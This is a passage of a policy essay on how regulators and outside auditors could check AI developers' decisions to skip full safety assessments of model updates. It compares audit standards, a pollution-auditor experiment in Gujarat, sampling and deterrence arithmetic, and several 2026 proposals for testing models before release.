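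METR's May review of Anthropic would do fairly well by that standard. It gives the dates on which METR exchanged drafts with Anthropic, describes the non-public material METR received, and discloses the confidentiality agreement and the veto. Readers can see that METR knew the follow-up conversations only from summaries, and can give its reassurance less weight. An audit card makes a reviewer's dependence on the developer harder to hide, though it cannot make the reviewer independent. For a negative determination, the most useful entry would be a list of the models the reviewer asked to see and did not get, which *Audit Cards* covers only in general terms under scope.

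### The *Frontier AI Auditing* proposal

In January 2026, before most of these arrangements existed, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues set out in *Frontier AI Auditing* how outside checks should develop. They want auditors to verify developers' safety and security claims and compare their practices with relevant standards, using "deep, secure access to non-public information". Auditors would examine the whole company, including how it makes safety decisions and the models that only its staff use.

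The proposal ranks audits by how far their conclusions depend on trusting the company. It calls the four steps AI Assurance Levels.

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, with heavy reliance on information from the company | The best of current practice; recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| 2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
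| 3 | More of the company's systems and processes, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

Checking most negative determinations would require at least the second level. An auditor whose review covers only the system they are given cannot find the versions that a developer decided not to assess. At the second level, the auditor could ask for governance records and compare them with a list of releases.

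Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and want the conclusion to lapse automatically when those conditions fail. Under this rule, a finding that a model needs no full reassessment might hold only until the developer gives the model new tools or discovers a better elicitation method. This would prevent an old finding from being applied to a very different product.

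The proposal calls for new reviews after "major changes", which raises the screening problem again because somebody has to decide which changes are major. If the developer decides, the auditor will not hear about changes the developer wrongly considers minor. The proposal addresses this with continuous automated monitoring, which could detect some changes in released models. The definition of frontier AI is helpfully broad, however, and includes any general-purpose model whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. That would probably cover Gemini 3.8 Flash.

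Many of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that already assess AI developers, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They know the practical difficulties well, but they also have an interest in seeing the field grow. However, to restrain auditors, the proposal recommends standard contract terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and a body to supervise auditors. It also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

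### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid the auditors

The strongest evidence that payment matters comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported too many violations risked losing customers.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator over two years. They randomly divided 473 plants between a control group, which continued to choose and pay its own auditors, and a treatment group. For the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements soon afterwards.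 In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on the accuracy of their readings.

Auditors in the control group, who worked under the old system, reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter, when 59% actually did. They therefore identified at most about 12% of the violators (7 out of 59). Many of their readings fell just below the legal limit, but repeat measurements showed that true emissions were typically higher.

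Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not. Some auditors worked in both groups at once and reported more honestly where the new rules applied, which suggests that the incentives made the difference rather than the auditors' skill or character. Plants also cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the drop coming from the worst polluters.

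The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show precisely how much each one contributed. Some of these changes would also transfer to AI better than others, because the field has few developers and few people qualified to review them.

Repeat measurement would transfer best to AI. A second team could rerun a random few of an evaluator's tests, which requires only one other competent organisation. The two teams would have to agree on elicitation methods beforehand, and the reruns would have to happen before the developer retired the model. Even then, conflicting AI test results would be less conclusive than conflicting measurements of a factory chimney's emissions, and would need investigating before anyone was accused of misreporting.

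A shared fund is also practical with only a handful of developers. Each could pay a fixed contribution into an independently run fund, so an organisation like Faculty would not have to bill the company it examines. But the fund would do little for METR, which depends on developers for access rather than fees. Reviewers in that position would need a right of access that a developer could not withdraw after a critical report.

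Assigning reviewers at random is much harder. SecureBio's specialists in biological threats cannot take over a study of alignment, and METR needed about 11 weeks to answer a few questions at one company. A new reviewer each year would spend much of that year learning how the company works. Developers also worry about secrets, and Anthropic keeps its model architecture from METR's embedded staff partly because those staff may also work for other companies. An outside body could instead choose from the reviewers qualified for a given task and rotate them every few years. Anthropic's Trust already approves reviewers, but the company selects them.

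Linking AI evaluators' pay to accuracy would work least well. In Gujarat, engineers could repeat many of each auditor's readings and calculate an error rate. An AI evaluator might examine three or four models a year, and nobody may know for a long time whether its conclusions were right.

Gujarat's auditors also reported to a regulator that could penalise factories, so the worst polluters had a reason to clean up once the auditors reported more honestly. The White House accord is voluntary, so an honest report on a developer that had signed it would put pressure on the developer mainly through publicity, customers and investors, unless a regulator with its own powers decided to act on it.

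## Which negative determinations should be reviewed, and by whom?

Examining one determination properly can take a team of experts weeks, and few people are qualified to do it, so someone has to choose which negative determinations get a close review and which get only a written record.

In a hypothetical case that helps to compare the choices, a developer trains a fully assessed model further on computer security. The new version scores 57 on a general index, up from 56. It would succeed at difficult hacking exercises 70% of the time, up from 40%, but nobody has run those exercises on it. Staff look only at the general index, as Google's framework would allow, and decide that the new version needs no full assessment. Their determination is a false negative, because the gain in hacking ability is large enough to call for expert testing.

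### From a written record to an outside decision

The least burdensome option is to require the developer to record its reasons. If the form required staff to list the cyber tests they had run on the security update, they would have to write "none", which might prompt someone to run some. Otherwise the record is useful only once an investigator or inspector reads it.

Records are easier to compare if the regulator sets the questions. Martino Lena proposes that the EU's AI Office keep a public list of the points in a model's life where developers must make value judgements, such as when to stop testing. Developers would map their decisions to the list and explain the principles behind them. The office could then see which company's choices regularly differed from the others', without dictating the answers.

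If the developer also has to send the record to an authority, an official learns that the security update exists and can ask why nobody tested its hacking ability. Publishing the record lets rivals and researchers ask the same question. They could also run public hacking exercises on both versions and find the jump in ability, unless the released model refused to attempt them. Publication takes more care because details of what a model can do might help attackers.

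The more demanding options add new testing by someone outside the company. A regulator can have reviewers test a random sample of cases or the cases closest to a capability threshold, or it can take the decision away from developers altogether. The estimates below assume that one review takes three testers two weeks, or six person-weeks. Two weeks is roughly the time the Frontier Model Forum allows for testing whether a model removes a particular obstacle to serious harm.

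| Option | Cost | Delay to release | Errors it could catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the "no" with reasons | A few staff hours per case | None | Omissions that staff notice while writing; others only if someone later reads the file |
| Notify an authority | A little more, plus an official's reading time | None if the notice goes out at release | Missing tests, wrong baselines, decisions out of line with other developers' |
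| Publish it | Perhaps a few days per case, mostly for redaction | Up to a few days | Claims that conflict with public test results |
| Review a random sample | Six person-weeks per case reviewed | None if the review follows release | Misjudgements and weak elicitation, but only in the cases drawn |
| Review cases near the threshold | Six person-weeks per case reviewed | About two weeks if the review comes first | Misjudged close cases, but not an ability that nobody suspected |
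| Outside body decides every case | Six person-weeks for every case | About two weeks, plus any queue | Honest and self-interested errors alike, as far as the body's own tests can detect them |

### What a random sample can find

Suppose the large developers together make 30 negative determinations a year, of which two are wrong. A regulator reviews six at random, and its reviewers recognise any error in the cases they read. They miss both errors only if both are among the 24 unread cases, which has a probability of (24/30) × (23/29), or 63%. They therefore have a 37% chance of finding at least one error. To raise that to at least 90%, the regulator would have to review 21 of the 30 cases.

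Reviewers will overlook some errors. If they recognise only half of the wrong determinations they read, the chance of finding one in a sample of six falls to 19%. Even if they read all 30, the chance would be only 75%. Six reviews thorough enough to catch every error are about as likely to find one as 12 reviews that catch half, so a regulator with a fixed budget shouldn't make its reviews shallower to cover more cases.

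As with the nuclear files, a small sample with no errors proves little. If 10 independent reviews find no error, the regulator can be fairly confident only that the error rate is below about 26% (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the 10 cases come from a fixed group of 30, the result is slightly more informative, but six of the 30 could still be wrong.

The regulator would need 59 clean reviews to bring that limit below 5%. The American nuclear regulator could draw 59 files from the tens of thousands that plants produce each year. An AI regulator reviewing 10 cases a year would need six years, and by then the models, tests and probably the staff would have changed. Sampling therefore cannot give a useful estimate of the error rate in an industry this small.

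### Choosing the close cases

Reviewers can find more errors with the same effort if they know which determinations are more likely to be wrong. Suppose 10 of the 30 determinations are about models near a capability threshold. The table shows the chance of finding at least one of the two errors with six reviews, again assuming that reviewers recognise every error they see.

| Where the two errors are | Six drawn from all 30 | Six drawn from the 10 close cases | Four close cases and two others |
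|---|---|---|---|
| Both among the close cases | 37% | 87% | 67% |
| One close, one elsewhere | 37% | 60% | 46% |
| Both elsewhere | 37% | 0% | 19% |

Reviewing only close cases works best when the regulator can tell which cases are close, but it is useless if the regulator's idea of "close" is badly wrong. A mixed sample, which also includes cases that don't appear close, detects fewer errors among the close cases but gives some protection against errors the regulator didn't expect. It also means developers can't rely on a low reported score to avoid review.

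Whether the security update qualifies for review depends on how the regulator defines a close case. If the definition uses the new version's cyber score, the update doesn't qualify, because it has no such score. If it uses the previous model's distance from the threshold, the update qualifies whenever that model had reached an alert threshold. A rule that also covers any version with extra training in a risk domain would include the update under either definition. Gemini 3.8 Flash would have qualified on both grounds.

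With few developers, a regulator may be able to review every close case instead of a sample. Reviewing all 10 close cases would take 60 person-weeks, and reviewing all 30 determinations would take 180, or about four people working full time for a year. Khan (2026) makes a similar point about the whole industry in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Governments usually license private assessors when there is too much work for officials, but there are only about five frontier laboratories. Khan thinks direct government assessment could be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent.

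The figure of 30 could be much too low. Khan notes that the volume might grow as versions and internal deployments multiply, and Google already runs its comparisons on checkpoints it never releases. Releases also bunch together. Four testers could handle 30 evenly spaced cases a year, but if three companies released models in the same week, at least one would have to wait.

### When the threat of review is enough

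A sample that rarely finds an error can still prevent some. A developer tempted to skip an assessment will think twice if its expected loss is greater than its gain:

chance of review × chance of detection × penalty > gain from a wrong "no"

Suppose skipping the assessment lets a developer release a model two weeks early, which is worth $5 million. If reviewers examine six of 30 cases, the chance of review is 20%. If they catch half of the errors in those cases, the developer faces a 10% chance of a penalty, so the penalty must exceed $50 million to deter it. California's maximum of $1 million would deter a developer only if the gain were below $100,000, and a developer that had followed its own framework might owe nothing. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, enough to deter it when the gain is up to $60 million, provided it expected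 to pay the full amount.

A regulator could also penalize developers by delaying their releases. A developer caught skipping a necessary assessment might lose the right to make its own determinations for a year. If it released 12 versions that year and an outside body took two weeks to review each, the delays would total 24 weeks. With a 10% chance of being caught, the expected loss would be 2.4 weeks, slightly more than the two weeks gained by skipping the assessment.

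In both examples, the sample has only a 19% chance of finding at least one of the year's two errors. It can still deter developers, but only if they cannot predict which cases reviewers will pick, believe that the penalty will follow, and know, or at least suspect, that their "no" is doubtful.

The staff who cleared the security update had no such suspicion, so a penalty for wrong answers would not have changed their decision. A penalty for failing to run cyber tests after security training might have changed it, because staff know whether they ran the tests. That breach is also easier to prove. Fining developers for honest mistakes would give them a reason to send harmless models for full assessment, which takes up the time of the same scarce experts.

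### Proposals for testing before release

In *Check Before Launch*, written for the Washington think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that every new frontier model should be required to undergo an independent evaluation before its American release, and that a model that fails should be barred from sale. Either the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body, or licensed private verifiers would evaluate the models. Sexton sees drawbacks in both. Government agencies can take years to act, and a president could use the power to block models for political reasons. Private verifiers would take fees from the companies they examine and would have more trouble than the government getting classified information.

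Vetting would cover the security update if it counted as a new frontier model. Sexton would define frontier models by the amount of training and by capability, and the update adds little training. He also wants evaluation to continue after release, which could cover the update later. But if the law covers only "new" models, somebody still has to decide whether to reassess the updated model.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would license private verifiers. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. Sexton objects that the bill never requires anyone to decide before release whether to block a model. The bill's supporters describe the verifiers' task in different ways. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), verifiers would judge whether companies' safety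 frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, by a member of the group that developed the idea, describes the task as an "independent crash test of the products themselves". A product test that included hacking would reveal the update's new ability, while a review of the framework might reveal why the developer missed it.

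Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes a standards body funded mostly by industry and overseen by the federal government. Hassabis co-founded Google DeepMind, so the body would test his company's models. At first, developers would voluntarily share their most capable models with the body up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before release in the United States. The body would update the tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write its own, which developers would not see in advance.

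Hassabis proposes that the body define "Frontier-class" models by their benchmark scores and exempt all others. If those benchmarks measured mainly general ability, a small, cheap model trained to hack could score below the threshold and be exempt from the cyber tests. The body could prevent this by also counting a model as Frontier-class if it scores high in any one risk domain.

#### Who could stop a release

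OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026, which Khan examines provision by provision, would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release. Unusually among these proposals, it also calls for "clear thresholds for when subsequent model versions require reevaluation". The security update would go back to CAISI if the threshold were based on cyber scores, but not if it were based on general scores.

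Under the blueprint, CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a model, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. Khan objects that the check would be weakest when CAISI had the most work, and suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. An extension would still let a developer plan its launch, and would give CAISI less reason to rush a difficult case.

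Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a federal agency that can block releases from its first day. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that under the company's June proposals, third parties would test for four dangers, including cyberattacks. The rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Because these thresholds apply to the company, a large developer's small update would not be exempt merely because it used little compute. Anthropic would still have to settle whether every update needs new tests or can wait for a six-monthly risk report.

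Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that in November, Amodei also called for mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally. These assessments would cover models that companies don't plan to release, which pre-release vetting misses. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI liked many of the proposals but doubted that Anthropic would fight for them. According to Bullock, the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted would have restricted the government's power to block models except when they posed imminent catastrophic harm.

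### Proposals for access and verification

*Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026 by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, starts instead with the information a regulator needs. It points out that the AI Security Institute depends on voluntary cooperation, which does not guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ".

The committee wants a new regulator, separate from the institute, that could require independent verification and delay or prohibit a model's deployment. The Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* summarises the recommendations, under which ministers would set the level of acceptable risk, the institute would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the result. A material change in the capabilities, safeguards or use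 of a designated high-risk system would trigger reassessment.

In principle, this rule fits the security update best because it covers a change in any capability and does not depend on a general score. But the developer in this case did not know that the capability had changed, so the regulator would need to test updates itself or require developers to run specified tests. The committee also acknowledges that American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, outside British jurisdiction. Britain could restrict a model's use at home but would find it harder to obtain the evidence.

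Ministers have not adopted the plan. The safeguards Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on 30 November include letting independent experts assess how well companies manage risks, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. He offered the institute's help with evaluations but did not call for a power to stop a release. Parliament's human rights committee had gone further in September, suggesting that high-risk systems might need approval before release, according to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026).

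The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* defends a lighter approach because of what it calls an "evidence dilemma". If governments act too early, they may lock in rules that do not work, but if they wait, society may suffer serious harm. According to the paper, California's mix of disclosure and verification should supply better evidence for later rules.

If the developer's published rule relied on general benchmarks, verifiers who checked only compliance with it would miss the problem with the security update. But publication would let an official notice the rule's weakness before any model avoided a full assessment because of it. Fixing one such rule could prevent many wrong determinations, with much less work than reviewing each one.

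### The case against mandatory review

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, makes the best-known objection. He calls the proposed standards body a "DMV for AI", after the American driving licence offices known for long queues. He argues that models would wait in line for tests while China caught up. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him as saying that American regulators take years to approve new aircraft and drugs.

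Hassabis proposes a 30-day review, but Google's last two Flash releases were three weeks apart, so at that pace the next version would be ready before the review of the current one ended. The race with China also limits the time available for review. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei thinks that American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead. A pause before release would not reduce that lead day for day, because the developer could continue its research, but it would cost the developer revenue and make customers wait longer for better products.

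The burden would also be uneven. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* points out that rich companies can afford expensive independent testing much more easily than others. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, fears that the leading laboratories will write the rules and close the market to later entrants. Hassabis and Anthropic would exempt small developers, which answers much of this objection. But Khan compares the requirements to a "tollbooth" that a start-up reaches just as it tries to join the frontier. Public funding for a company's first reviews would reduce that burden, though none of these proposals includes it.

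Reviewer capacity is probably the most serious practical problem. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and wants at least $100 million a year. Khan thinks the main shortage would be of experts, who can earn far more at the companies they would be testing. An overworked body might approve models after a quick look, and customers would then trust a negative determination that nobody had properly checked. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers who want tighter control of AI, think this could happen even with enough staff, because nobody knows how to reliably determine what dangers a model might pose. Common Dreams reports their warning that companies could "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

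Secrecy makes a good review harder, because reviewers need details that would help a rival or an attacker, and each additional person with access could leak them. It also makes a bad review more dangerous, because developers and the public cannot tell a safety decision from a political one if officials keep their reasons secret. Sexton gives a strong example against his own side. The June 2026 export control order against Anthropic followed another company's discovery of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, not a systematic evaluation, and the government never explained why it later lifted the restrictions.

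Mandatory review could also delay safety fixes. Suppose users discover a way around a model's safeguards, and the developer retrains the model to block it. If every new version has to wait two weeks for approval, the unsafe version stays in use for two more weeks. Exempting safety fixes would solve this, but a developer could then call a broader update a safety fix because it also patched a flaw. A sensible exemption would let developers release fixes immediately but require them to run the cyber and biology tests within days.

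#### Disclosure and lawsuits instead

Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, a 2025 proposal by the policy writer Dean Ball, offers an alternative to review. Developers that spend heavily on AI research would have to disclose how they evaluate and reduce the most serious risks, and people harmed by AI could sue under existing law. The proposed law would not regulate how companies develop models. Ball asks legislators for a few years of restraint while everyone learns more about the technology. Sexton cites a later article of his in support of licensed private verifiers, so his position may have softened since.

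Ball's plan costs little and causes no delay. Outsiders would learn about the developer's general approach but not about the decision on the security update. The prospect of a lawsuit gives the developer a reason to be careful, though victims would first have to trace the harm to the model. Khan objects to relying on liability because damages paid after a catastrophe do not undo it. Lawsuits are therefore a reasonable remedy for ordinary harms but a poor substitute for testing when a single error could kill thousands of people.

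### Matching the review to the case

The objections about delay, capacity and fixes are strong against a body that must approve every version, but they have little force against a short notice for each negative determination or against reviews after release. A notice takes a few hours to prepare, so there is a good case for requiring one for every version that a large developer releases or uses widely internally. The notice should name the baseline, list the tests in each risk domain and identify any domain the developer did not test.

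Testing before release is easiest to justify for close cases, such as versions whose predecessor had reached an alert threshold or whose extra training was in a risk domain. The security update would then get its cyber tests before attackers could use it, while a routine update to a weak model would be released without delay. Reviewing a few of the remaining cases at random would show whether the definition of a close case was too narrow.

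At the present scale, a public body with a right of access could do most of the reviews itself, bringing in specialists for subjects such as virology. It would not depend on fees from developers, and it could see classified evidence more easily than a private firm could. To limit political interference, it should give the developer written reasons and a chance to appeal. If it had more cases than its staff could handle, it could license private reviewers and assign them to cases itself.

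Congress is unlikely to create such a body soon. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks that after the November 2026 elections an AI bill could probably win the 60 Senate votes needed to end a filibuster. But President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin thinks narrower measures have better prospects, such as whistleblower protections and mandatory reporting of incidents to Congress. Either could reveal a wrong negative determination, but only after an employee noticed the mistake or the model caused an incident.
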